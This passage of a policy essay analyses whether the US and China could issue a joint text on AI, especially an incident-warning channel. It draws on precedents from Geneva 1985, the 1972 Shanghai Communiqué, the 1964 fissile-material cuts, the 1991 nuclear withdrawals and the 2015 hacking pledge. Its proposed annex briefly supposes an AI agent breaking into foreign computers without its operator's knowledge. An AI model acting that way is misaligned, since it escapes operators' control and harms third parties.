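| Subject | American position | Chinese position | What a joint sentence would contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human judgment "firmly in command" (Bessent) | AI under human control (Xi, Wang) | Nothing, if it stays general |
| Warning of incidents | A direct channel for serious incidents (Bessent) | The same channel, in the September list | Nothing |
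| Regulation | Against "robust regulation" (Trump, in most reports) | Rules and standards to discuss jointly (Wang) | Trump, if it requires strict rules; probably not, if it only shares testing practice |
| Global rules | Against global governance (Kratsios) | "Globally applicable" rules (Wang) | Kratsios, if it endorses them; Wang, if it rejects them |
| The UN | Against control by international bodies (Kratsios) | The UN as main channel (Guo) | Kratsios, if it gives the UN the lead |
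| Chips | Present restrictions are proper (Bessent) | The new rule is coercion (Guo) | One side or the other |

The two governments' public positions overlap on human control and incident warnings, which are also the two subjects on which they have already published similar words, in 2024 and in September 2026. Public positions are therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a joint text on either. If no short statement about the incident channel appears in Miami, the first explanations to consider are the negotiators' time and mandate, or a preference for separate texts.

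The two sides agree on less than their shared vocabulary suggests, though. Wang asked for human control and global rules in the same conversation, so Chinese drafters may want both in the same document. American drafters would then have to refuse one even though they like the other. Separate announcements would let each government include only what it wants.

### Geneva, 1985: a dissenter, a leak and a joint statement

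In November 1985 President Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, prepared to meet in Geneva for the first US-Soviet summit in six years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other hard-liners had opposed the summit, but Secretary of State George Shultz had persuaded a wavering Reagan to go, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*. Weinberger was not in the delegation.

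On 13 November Weinberger sent Reagan a confidential letter. It asked the president to avoid two specific concessions, as Los Angeles Times' *Advisers’ Discord Clouds Reagan’s Arrival in Geneva* (1985) describes:

- a pledge to keep observing SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which the Senate had never ratified
- a promise to follow the strict reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which would restrict work on Reagan's planned missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars"

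The New York Times and the Washington Post printed the letter on 16 November, the day Reagan flew to Geneva. When a reporter on the president's plane asked whether the leak was an attempt to sabotage the summit, a senior official said, "Sure it was." The Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov called it an attempt to "torpedo" the arms talks. Asked whether Weinberger would lose his job, Reagan replied, "Hell, no", according to the White House's *News Summary* (1985).

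Other public statements suggested there would be no joint text. Spokesman Larry Speakes told reporters on 17 November that the White House would not judge the meetings by "the number of pieces of paper produced" (White House, *Press Briefings by Larry Speakes*, 1985). An American official involved in the preparations told the Los Angeles Times that any signal to the arms negotiators would probably not come in a formal statement. According to the National Security Archive (2005), the two governments had no agreed draft because the Americans had objected to preparing one. The Soviets had evidently tried, since the file list in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985* (1985) includes a memo about a Soviet draft communiqué.

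#### How the text came about

The leaders took up the question only in their last formal session, on the afternoon of 20 November. The American record, the State Department's *Geneva (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 6th Session* (1985), has Shultz laying out five possible outcomes:

1. a written compilation of everything the two sides had agreed
2. the signing of some document, such as an exchanges agreement that was already complete
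3. separate statements at one site, coordinated "to avoid surprises" and with parallel language where possible
4. a short joint report that the leaders had met and would meet again, followed by each side's own statement
5. individual statements at different sites

Gorbachev replied that the Soviets had wanted a communiqué all along and had dropped the idea when the Americans seemed uninterested. He said he would accept a joint document, but thought a list of minor agreements would look inappropriate. Reagan took some of the blame for the confusion and explained that he had disliked having a prearranged communiqué. By then he had read out a paragraph on nuclear arms and proposed it as a joint statement.

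That night Assistant Secretary of State Rozanne Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet Foreign Ministry negotiated the text until about six in the morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The leaders issued it a few hours later. The statement, which the Reagan Library (1985) reproduces, covers more than a dozen subjects, from chemical weapons to fusion research, and includes the words "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

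Reagan's draft paragraph said that offensive nuclear arms "will be significantly reduced", using the general concept of 50% cuts, and that there "will be" an interim agreement on medium-range missiles. In the weaker final text, the leaders called only for "early progress" where they had common ground, which included the "principle" of 50% cuts and the "idea" of an interim agreement.

#### What Weinberger's dissent achieved

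The joint statement mentions neither SALT II nor the ABM Treaty, the two subjects of Weinberger's letter. This was the result he had asked for, but the letter probably did not cause it. Speakes told reporters that Reagan had set policy on SALT II in June and on the ABM Treaty a few weeks before the summit, and had never planned to review Soviet compliance before December. Reagan was also personally committed to SDI, which Gorbachev wanted to stop. The administration kept to its strict reading of the ABM Treaty even though the letter urged it to abandon that reading. The columnist Yoder (1985), in *Why the Dither Over Weinberger Letter?*, thought the letter revealed nothing that Gorbachev didn't know.

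The case suggests that an official who dissents from outside the talks can't do much to stop a text that the leader wants, though the leader's own commitments did limit its contents. Putnam's theory explains this quite well. Reagan and Gorbachev could both defend the statement at home because it left out what they disagreed about, and they described it differently. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev emphasized the sentence on nuclear war, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had not given up SDI. Time's *Lobbying Through Leaks* reported that cabinet members cheered the president's return. There is little sign that Reagan suffered politically for reversing himself on the value of a joint document.

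The comparison with 2026 has limits. US-Soviet summits had normally produced joint texts, and Gorbachev had asked for one. No public evidence shows that Trump or Xi has asked for one on AI. Weinberger's department also had little to carry out, because the statement mostly promised further talks. A Commerce Department that had to change its export rules, or a military that had to change its procedures, could obstruct much more easily.

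A leaked objection may come from people who want the talks to succeed. In 1985, some officials suspected that someone at the State Department had leaked the letter to discredit Weinberger, according to United Press International's report in the White House news summary. The Pentagon denied any part in the leak.

### A rule for reading statements

A public statement is strong evidence that the two governments won't agree on a joint sentence only if it rejects what the sentence would promise and comes from the leader or from an official whose agency would have to carry out that promise. Speakers tend to stress what their listeners want to hear, so a remark that goes against the audience's expectations deserves more weight. Bessent's "no illusions" remark, in a speech to a group that promotes better relations with China, is a modest example.

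Most of the hard-line statements from 2025 and 2026 rule out a subject but leave open whether talks end in a joint communiqué or separate announcements. Kratsios rejected global governance, but the United States still signed the declaration in New Delhi. Guo insisted on the UN but welcomed the bilateral dialogue in the same answer. Speakes's remark about pieces of paper did concern the form of the outcome, but it only lowered expectations, and Reagan changed course within four days. Only a much blunter statement would rule out a joint text, such as Trump or Xi saying that the two countries would sign nothing together on AI, and neither is known to have said so.

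Arrangements for the meeting may be more informative than speeches about it. While Speakes was playing down documents in 1985, American and Soviet officials were negotiating over a joint appearance on the morning after the summit was due to end. The Los Angeles Times reported this two days before the leaders met. An extra day in the Miami schedule, or a joint appearance with no obvious purpose, would be a better reason to expect a joint text than another friendly speech.

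## Writing a joint text when the two sides disagree

Even when both leaders want a joint text, their officials have to find sentences that both governments can publish. Diplomats have four common devices for doing so without settling the underlying dispute:

- give each side's view separately, under its own name
- pick a verb that reports a position without endorsing it
- leave a disputed term undefined
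- reuse a sentence that both sides have already accepted

President Nixon and Premier Zhou Enlai issued the Shanghai Communiqué at the end of Nixon's visit to China in February 1972. It uses the first three devices, and later communiqués reused parts of it. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, backed opposite sides in Vietnam and disagreed about who should rule Taiwan. The declassified drafting records show fairly precisely what the two sides gave up to use each device.

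The two governments had already negotiated a much shorter text in July 1971, when Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, went to Beijing in secret to arrange Nixon's visit. Each side wanted the other to look like the one who had asked for it. Kissinger's aide Winston Lord recalls in ADST's oral history *Nixon goes to China* (2013) that they bargained over this for hours. The announcement, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry quotes, begins "Knowing of President Nixon's expressed desire to visit" and then reports Zhou's invitation. Both statements were true, and neither government appeared to be begging for the meeting.

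### Zhou rejects the American draft

Kissinger returned to Beijing in October 1971 with a draft communiqué for the end of Nixon's visit. He later called it "a standard communique", according to China Daily's *Road to Shanghai Communique relived 50 years on*, meaning one that reported progress without being very specific. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) describes how Kissinger wanted to stress agreement and say little about disagreements. Zhou wanted a text that stated them honestly, without the "banality" and "untruthful appearance" of Soviet communiqués.

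The drafts are in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*. The first American draft already gave the two sides' positions on Taiwan separately. The Chinese reply of 24 October did the same for nearly every subject. It set out China's views on revolution, Vietnam, Korea and Japan at length, and followed each with the words "The U.S. side stated" and a blank for the Americans to fill.

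Lord began redrafting at about ten that night and woke Kissinger at about three to take over, according to Zhao (2022). After two more days of exchanging drafts, the two sides had settled 80 to 85 percent of the text. Burr and colleagues count seven drafts and nearly ten hours of talks on the communiqué that October.

Kissinger explained Zhou's preference after the trip, in a briefing reproduced in the Nixon Foundation's *HAK Briefing For White House Staff* (2019). Americans could justify the visit as practical foreign policy, but China's leaders had to reconcile it with principles they had taught for decades and reassure their allies. In the final text, reproduced in the American Institute in Taiwan's *US Joint Communique 1972* (1972), the Chinese side gives its "firm support" to the peoples of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia and to North Korea's plan for unification.

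The two sides bargained over each other's statements even though each stated its views separately. The Chinese wrote in their half of the draft that "the people want to make revolution". American drafters changed this to "want justice" and later to "want progress". In February the Chinese insisted on "revolution", and Kissinger gave way, remarking that it would make some people "extremely unhappy". Vice Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua objected when the Americans called their own Vietnam proposal a "just basis" for peace, and suggested that both sides drop their adjectives.

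A joint communiqué that records disagreement differs from a pair of separate announcements mainly in that the two sides bargain over it. Much of the Shanghai Communiqué consists of separate US and Chinese statements, but each government had read the other's in advance and agreed to publish it.

### The American sentence on Taiwan

The first American draft said that the United States "acknowledges" a view held by Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, that "there is but one China". The governments in Beijing and Taipei both held this view, and each claimed to be China's rightful government. The verb let Washington report their shared view without adopting it or choosing between them. The Chinese drafters kept the verb in their own version of the American statement, and the two sides argued about the wording that followed it.

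| Draft | American response to the "one China" view | How the dispute should end | American troops on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 22 October 1971 | "takes note of that position" | "equitable and peaceful resolution" | No mention |
| Chinese, 24 October 1971 | None | The Chinese settle "this internal question by themselves" | All leave after the US has left Indochina |
| American, 25 October 1971 | "does not challenge that position" | "equitable and peaceful resolution" | Gradual reduction as tensions in Asia diminish |
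| Agreed in Beijing, 25 February 1972 | "does not challenge that position" | "peaceful settlement", "by the Chinese themselves" | Gradual reduction "as the tension in the area diminishes"; full withdrawal as the final aim |

"Does not challenge" goes further than "takes note" because it suggests that Washington will not argue the point. Kissinger warned Zhou in October that he was ahead of official American policy on Taiwan and could not guarantee that Nixon would agree to all of it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. By February the Americans had also accepted added wording that all Chinese consider Taiwan a part of China.

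The last serious problem was the withdrawal of US troops from Taiwan. Nixon needed to attach a condition so that Congress would not accuse him of giving something for nothing. Zhou could not accept one, because he considered Taiwan Chinese territory. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) for the afternoon of 25 February records the two sides trying out phrases. Zhou pointed out that if they wrote "tensions in the area", people would ask, "what area?" Kissinger suggested the Taiwan Strait, and Zhou replied that there were no longer any tensions there.

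That night the two sides settled on "the area" anyway and left it undefined. American officials could take it to include Vietnam, while Beijing could take it to mean the strait, which was already calm. The ambiguity was fairly safe because Kissinger had privately told Zhou that Washington intended to withdraw 3,000 troops, about 40 percent of the total, over the next year regardless of the wording.

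The two sides handled one more disagreement outside the text. Nixon wanted "the Chinese on both sides of the Strait" instead of "the Chinese themselves". According to a second White House *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), from that night, Zhou refused the change but let Kissinger tell the press that the two phrases meant the same thing and that Beijing agreed. An oral understanding like this can save a joint text late in the negotiations, but later officials will quote the text and may not know about the understanding.

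### The State Department's late objections

Nixon and Kissinger kept Secretary of State William Rogers out of the drafting. Rogers and Assistant Secretary Marshall Green first saw the text on the way to Hangzhou or after they arrived, when Nixon and the Chinese Politburo had already approved it. According to Lord, they called it a disaster, especially on Taiwan. Lord thought they criticized it mostly because they resented being excluded, but he conceded that "State should have been included".

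Nixon feared that State Department officials would leak their objections, and sent Kissinger to reopen the talks. Lord remembers Zhou handling the awkward session with great skill, but a third White House *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) lists Qiao, not Zhou, as the senior Chinese official. The session ran from 10:20 p.m. to 1:40 a.m., with the communiqué due the next day.

| American request | Result |
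|---|---|
| Three small changes to the Taiwan paragraph, such as "the Chinese" for "all Chinese" | Qiao refused all three |
| Avoid naming defense commitments to Japan and South Korea alone | The Americans removed both commitments and wrote of "close ties" and "friendly relations" |
| Put the American statement before the Chinese one | Each government puts its own statement first in the version it publishes |
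| Mention Rogers's talks with the Chinese foreign minister | Qiao agreed |

Qiao told Kissinger that if the Americans persisted on Taiwan, "the result will be no communique", and added that Mao would consider the visit fruitful either way. The threat may have been partly a bluff, since Mao had also told Nixon that people would ask why they could not "succeed the first time", according to the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué*. Kissinger did not test it because he thought the difference between "all" and "the" was too small to fight over.

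The defense commitments were a substantive problem because the United States had treaties with several Asian governments, including Taiwan's, and a text that named only two would make the others wonder whether theirs still held. Adding Taiwan would have ended the negotiation, so the drafters removed all mention of the treaties from the text. Kissinger then reaffirmed the defense relationship with Taiwan orally at a press briefing in Shanghai.

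Despite this care, Taiwan's ambassador, James Shen, soon asked Kissinger why Washington did not challenge Beijing's claim to govern all of China. According to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII*, Kissinger answered that the sentence covered only the claims that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it.

For an AI text, the departments most likely to object to the draft, as Rogers did, are Commerce, which writes the chip rules, and Defense. Showing them the draft before the presidents approve it would cause much less trouble than showing it to them afterward.

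### One verb in English, two in Chinese

The two sides also disagreed over a translation in Hangzhou. The English draft promised that neither country "will seek hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region. Qiao explained that his side had mistranslated the Chinese, which meant "should". Kissinger objected that "will" commits a government, while "should" is only a general moral statement. He suspected that Beijing wanted to keep the option of accusing Washington of hegemony. Qiao's colleague Zhang Wenjin replied, "Exactly, and we give you the same option on an equal basis," and Kissinger accepted "should".

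The two governments reused the clause in November 1973. Scowcroft (1973), Kissinger's deputy, reported to Nixon that the new communiqué would take the Shanghai text and extend its promise about hegemony from the Asia-Pacific to the whole world. But reusing earlier wording did not guarantee a joint text. An American draft for President Gerald Ford's 1975 visit, *Joint Communique (Draft)* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975), repeated the phrase "expounded their respective positions", but Ford came home without a communiqué.

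The most lasting problem came from reusing "acknowledges". The Chinese version of the 1972 communiqué translated it as *renshidao*, roughly "is aware". The January 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations kept the English verb, with the United States acknowledging "the Chinese position" on Taiwan, but changed the Chinese verb to *chengren*. *Chengren* can mean "acknowledge" in the sense of admitting a fact, but it is also the normal word for diplomatic recognition. The same communiqué uses it where the United States recognizes Beijing as China's sole legal government.

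A Chinese reader could therefore conclude that Washington had recognized both points, while an American reader saw two different verbs. Senator Jacob Javits raised the discrepancy at a hearing that February, and Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher replied that the United States regarded the English text as binding. The communiqué has no clause on which language governs, so Beijing was free to rely on the Chinese text.

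The August 1982 communiqué on arms sales to Taiwan repeated the sentence, with "acknowledged" in the English text and the verb for "recognized" in the Chinese. By reusing agreed wording, the drafters avoided reopening the issue, but they also put the discrepancy into a second official document. Chinese officials still insist that the United States recognized that Taiwan is part of China, and American officials still answer that it only acknowledged the Chinese view.

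The drafters in 1982 also left the timing open by writing that American reductions in arms sales would lead "over a period of time" to a final resolution. President Reagan wrote in an internal memorandum that the reductions depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. The communiqué at most implies that link, and Beijing has never accepted it. Because the communiqué sets no date and states no condition, neither government can use the text to prove that the other broke it.

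The three communiqués served their purpose by letting the two countries cooperate for decades while disagreeing about Taiwan. Both sides could tolerate the ambiguity about who owns Taiwan because no official had to act on the word "acknowledges" at a particular moment. Ambiguity would be harder to tolerate in an agreement on a channel for AI incidents, because someone has to decide whether to use the channel, perhaps within minutes.

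### A two-sentence draft on the incident channel

The following draft is the author's own, and neither government has proposed it. It shows which of the four devices would help with the channel both governments announced in September 2026.

> By 31 March 2027, the United States and China will open their communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), which the United States calls super intelligence (SI). Each side will name one office to answer the channel at all hours, and will use it to warn the other of any such incident it judges likely to do the other serious harm.

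The phrase "bilateral communication channel" comes from the September announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. As in 1972, each government would name its own country first in the version it publishes. The draft does not use separate statements of position because its purpose is to state a duty that both sides share.

#### The name of the technology

Washington would give up having its term stand alone, and Beijing would have to publish a term it has so far avoided. Attributing the term to the Americans solves this, as attribution did for the views on Taiwan, because the clause reports what the Americans call the technology without committing China to anything. It also makes clear that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing here, so neither side could later argue that the channel covers only the most powerful systems.

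If Beijing refused even that, each government could use its own term in its own version, and the two could exchange notes confirming that the terms are equivalent. The result would be close to the matching announcements of September, with the notes as the only real gain.

#### What counts as an incident

Here the draft lets whichever government has the information decide whether to warn the other. Washington would give up an objective threshold, such as the threat to national security in its New York proposal. Beijing would accept a duty to warn, which it has not yet done in public. Both would lose most of their ability to complain about a missing warning, since the government that stayed silent could always reply that it judged the danger to be small.

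The drafters could narrow the disagreement by using examples. In Hangzhou, Kissinger asked for the words "in such fields as" before a list of planned exchanges, so that nobody would think the list was complete. An annex on AI could introduce a few cases the same way, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers without its operator's knowledge.

Translators would need to take care with "incident". It could become *shijian*, which covers any kind of event, or *shigu*, which means an accident and would leave out deliberate attacks. They should translate "will" as *jiang*, which marks the future, rather than as a word for "should". The draft also avoids the phrase "in the other's territory", because using it would require officials to decide whether an incident in Taiwan counts as one in China.

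#### Who answers

Neither government has decided who will staff the channel, and the draft requires only that each choose one office. Each would give up the option of having several agencies share the job or compete for it. The public text does not have to name either office.

The Shanghai Communiqué set a useful precedent for vague wording by promising contact "through various channels" without listing them. Kissinger and Qiao agreed that if reporters asked, they would reply that the matter was still under discussion. Meanwhile, Kissinger planned to send secret messages through China's ambassador in New York. The public wording could be vague because the Americans, at least, already had a working arrangement in mind. No such arrangement is known for AI, so a similar phrase might only hide the fact that the two sides haven't chosen anyone to handle contact.

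#### The date

The September texts set no date for opening the channel. A specific date would reduce each government's flexibility but avoid repeating the confusion between "by" and "in" November. If the two sides could not agree on one, they could use "as soon as possible", as Beijing did for the planned military memorandum. But the experience of 1982 suggests that a promise without a date can stay unfulfilled indefinitely without anyone clearly breaking it.

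#### What wording can't settle

| Choice | Device | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Attribution to one side | Almost nothing |
| Date | A calendar date in both versions | Whether the offices will be ready |
| Who answers | A duty to name an office, without naming it in public | Which agency has the authority at home |
| Incident | Each side's own judgment, with examples | Whether a government must report what it would rather hide |

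The name and the date are almost entirely matters of wording. A few experienced drafters could probably settle both in an afternoon, so neither convincingly explains why there is no joint text on the channel. The choice of office is up to each government, and the other side can speed it up with a deadline but can't make it for them.

The two sides disagree about the substance of the duty to report. A government may not want to admit that one of its companies lost control of a model, or that its intelligence services were using one. Drafters could add a promise not to use reports to enforce chip controls, but better wording would not make American officials willing to keep it.

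The two governments could still sign the draft without resolving this, and an open line with a weak duty to use it may be better than no line. But the joint text would not be much firmer than the September announcements on that duty, which matters most in an emergency. It would mainly add the date and the named offices, which either side could check by sending a test message on 1 April.

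## When each government acts at home instead, and whether it lasts

The United States and China can also make AI safer without agreeing on a joint text, if each government sets rules at home. Officials can do this quickly and in their own words, but the other side then has little to hold them to. Three earlier cases help in judging how long such steps last: cuts in the production of nuclear explosives in 1964, withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and promises against commercial hacking in 2015. After 1964 one side probably produced more than before, but the 1991 steps led to some of the fastest nuclear reductions ever made.

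### What governments gain and give up

The most obvious gain from acting separately is speed. President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for new ideas on nuclear weapons in early September 1991 and announced the result about three weeks later. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which he had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Each government can also present the step as its own success, which helps a leader who doesn't want to appear to have given way. And each can reverse its own step. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. He had promised Beijing nothing, so Trump owed it no explanation when he revoked the order on his first day back in office.

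Without shared wording, though, the two governments may regulate different things under the same name. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese rules on AI *anquan* deal at least as much with forbidden content as with dangerous models. Neither government gains a right to check what the other does, and one accused of breaking a commitment can easily reply that it never made one.

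A joint text can contain two national pledges, as the 2014 climate announcement did, and a unilateral declaration can legally bind a state if the state intends it to. Most parallel measures are protected by neither a joint text nor a legal commitment.

### 1964: two announcements on one day

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. From 1956 American officials proposed that both superpowers stop producing these materials for weapons, under inspection. The Soviet Union refused, mainly because it was behind. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a freeze in mid-1963 would leave the United States with three times as much material as the Soviet Union. In February 1964 the Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin asked, in effect, why the Americans should expect his country to accept a halt when they had been producing for five years longer. *We can't go on the way we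 are* (Burr, 2010) includes the cable that reports the conversation.

President Lyndon Johnson had meanwhile tried a smaller step that involved no inspection. In January 1964 he announced a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors. On 9 March he privately proposed to Khrushchev that they announce further cuts jointly, according to the State Department. Khrushchev was slow to answer, and on 17 April Johnson told him he planned to speak on the 20th and asked whether he could mention parallel Soviet action.

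Khrushchev's reply, *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, shows why a joint announcement would have been difficult. He accepted "parallel actions" in principle and promised a statement on the same day. But he wanted to base the Soviet cut on the total output of the NATO countries and didn't know what France intended, so he gave no figure for uranium.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
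|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Production down 20% | Stop building two large new reactors | Military production already ending |
| Enriched uranium | Production down 40% | A reduction, without a figure | Supplies already cut to the minimum needed |
| Period | Four years, counting earlier cuts | Not fixed | No new cut |
| Inspection by the other side | None | None | None |

The leaders described the result differently. In his message, Khrushchev called it a measure that "it is now possible to consider agreed". Three days after the announcements, Johnson (1964), in *The President's News Conference*, insisted that they "do not constitute a new international agreement or contract of any sort". He said the United States had acted on its own initiative and the others had then made their own decisions, and he called the policy "restraint by mutual example".

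The confusion appeared in the British Parliament within a day. According to Hansard (1964), the parliamentary record, the opposition peer Lord Henderson pointed out that these were unilateral decisions, which any government could change at will and nobody would inspect. Lord Carrington, speaking for the government, agreed entirely but then called the result "a small but useful agreement".

#### What happened to production

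The United States did stop making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the mid-1960s, according to the Department of Energy. It gave up little by doing so, since President Johnson himself described the materials as "unneeded".

Soviet plutonium output rose instead. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, estimated each Soviet reactor's annual production. His figures for the three production sites add up to about 1.9 metric tons in 1963, 3.1 in 1964 and 4.3 in 1967. The estimates rely partly on assumptions about how hard the reactors ran, but errors in those assumptions could hardly make a cut look like a doubling.

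It is less clear whether Khrushchev broke his promise. He had promised to stop building two reactors but had not promised to make less plutonium. Staff of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in a declassified history written after Johnson left office, called it "doubtful" that the Soviet Union stopped building them. In Diakov's estimates, one large reactor at the closed city of Tomsk-7 started producing in 1965. It may have been one of the two, or Khrushchev may have meant others that never opened.

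Khrushchev's uranium announcement committed him to even less. He published neither a starting level nor a target, so nobody could show that he had failed to make a reduction. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) traces steady growth in Soviet enrichment plants after 1964. The first centrifuges at one of them, Krasnoyarsk-45, started up in June 1964, two months after the announcement. Some of the new capacity later made fuel for power stations, but few Soviet power reactors existed in the 1960s, and production of highly enriched uranium ended only in 1988.

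Johnson had offered inspection of a closed American plant. According to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, answered that the traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". The United States later placed one closed reactor under international safeguards anyway, but the Soviets did not do the same.

Khrushchev had hoped to use mutual example again, for troop withdrawals from Germany, but he lost power that October, and his successors had not signed any agreement. The announcements brought Johnson some credit abroad, although the Chinese government said the Americans had deceived the Soviet Union.

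### 1991: withdrawals eight days apart

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar steps.

| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Bring home and destroy all: about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for Lance missiles | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines; no totals |
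| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many | Remove from surface ships and general-purpose submarines; destroy some |
| Air defense warheads | None deployed | Withdraw from units; destroy some |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |

Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, added steps in January 1992. Yeltsin promised to destroy a third of the short-range naval warheads and half of the warheads for air defense and short-range aircraft.

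The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no prior understanding when Bush announced the nuclear withdrawals. He sent letters to Gorbachev, Yeltsin and close allies only hours before he spoke, and followed up by telephone. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", because the United States would act by itself and challenge Moscow to do something comparable. According to Koch, the withdrawals would go ahead whatever Moscow did, and the only American proposals that required a Soviet response were those for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty.

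Partly as a result, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its biggest drop ever in so short a time. Treaties and the end of the Cold War also contributed. By May 1992 Russia had also brought home the Soviet short-range warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

#### What nobody verified

Neither government gave the other a list of its short-range warheads or let the other watch their destruction. Allied governments knew that American artillery shells had left their territory, and Ukraine knew that the trains had gone to Russia. But nobody outside Russia could follow a warhead from a depot to the workshop where technicians took it apart.

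The size of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 was also unknown, with estimates running from 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. That gap is more than four times the number of land-based warheads the United States promised to destroy. Russian officials later reported progress in fractions, such as a third or a half, which are hard to check when the total is secret.

In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully met its commitments. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The United States could cite two presidents' public statements, but it had no agreed text that defined what Russia had to do.

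The withdrawals probably succeeded as far as they did because both governments wanted them anyway. Bush's advisers and the Soviet army both worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose, because Germany had reunited and the Lance missile could reach little beyond German and Czechoslovak territory.

### 2015: a promise about hacking

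In June and July 2015 American officials disclosed that intruders had copied government personnel files and background checks on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Officials privately blamed China. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen trade secrets. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, there for several days of talks.

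On 25 September, each government announced that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also set up twice-yearly ministerial talks on cybercrime. Glaser and Hindel found that officials had negotiated the cyber passages line by line. The matching announcements therefore reflected a clear prior understanding, which each government then had to carry out inside its own agencies.

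The promise did not cover the breach that had done most to create the crisis. Stealing a government's personnel files is ordinary espionage, which both countries practice and neither wanted to give up. Beijing denied responsibility for the breach and announced in December 2015 that it had arrested some criminals over it.

#### Did Chinese hacking fall?

The best-known measurement comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the security company FireEye. The company followed 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 active break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

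The promise can't explain most of that fall, because FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the announcements. Several other explanations fit the earlier date better:

- In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies.
- Security firms had begun to publish the names and methods of Chinese groups, which forced those groups to rebuild their tools.
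- Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and attacking corruption, and some officers had been hacking companies for private profit.
- Some of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding.

The last of these would mean that FireEye's findings partly reflected a reduced ability to detect intrusions. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike had blocked the attempts, so there was no theft to measure, but some of those involved had evidently either not received the new instructions or ignored them.

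The promise may still have helped keep the numbers low once they had fallen. It gave American officials a standard to cite, and the sanctions remained available. At most, the figures support a modest effect for perhaps two years.

#### The relapse

Trump's first administration and Beijing repeated the promise in October 2017. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of that promise. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. Prosecutors traced part of that campaign back to 2014, so some of it had continued through the quiet years. Beijing denied the charges.

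By then the two countries were in a tariff war. Beijing had made the promise partly under threat of economic punishment, so it had less to lose by breaking it once Washington was imposing such punishment for other reasons. The twice-yearly talks had also lapsed after the change of administration, although a successor dialogue met once.

### What made the steps last

| | 1964 | 1991 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
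| Understanding beforehand | Private messages over about two months | Hours of notice | Several days of intense talks, after longer contacts |
| What the other side could see | Little of Soviet output | Withdrawals in part, destruction hardly at all | Attacks on its own companies, if it detected them |
| Cost of a breach | None stated | Damage to a rapidly improving relationship | Sanctions |
| Did both sides want the step anyway? | Only the United States | Yes, for the most part | China only in part |
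| Result | American cuts; Soviet output rose | Very large cuts, with Russian compliance in doubt | Low numbers for about two years, then relapse |

Private understandings had less effect than one might expect. Johnson and Khrushchev exchanged several messages in 1964, and Soviet plutonium output still doubled. Bush told Gorbachev almost nothing in advance and got the largest response. An understanding can define what is being promised, but the 1964 exchange did not, because Khrushchev would not name a figure. The 2015 talks produced a definition narrow enough for American prosecutors to use three years later.

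Visibility seems to have mattered mainly for detecting breaches. The 2015 case is encouraging because the evidence was on the victims' computers, so the United States did not need inspectors in China. But skilled intruders leave less evidence, and naming a culprit can take years.

The threat of a penalty appears to have led China to negotiate in 2015. The threat worked only while Washington could credibly hold the penalty back in return for good behavior. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but self-interest separates 1991 from 1964 most clearly. A government is unlikely to give up something it needs more of just because a rival no longer needs it.

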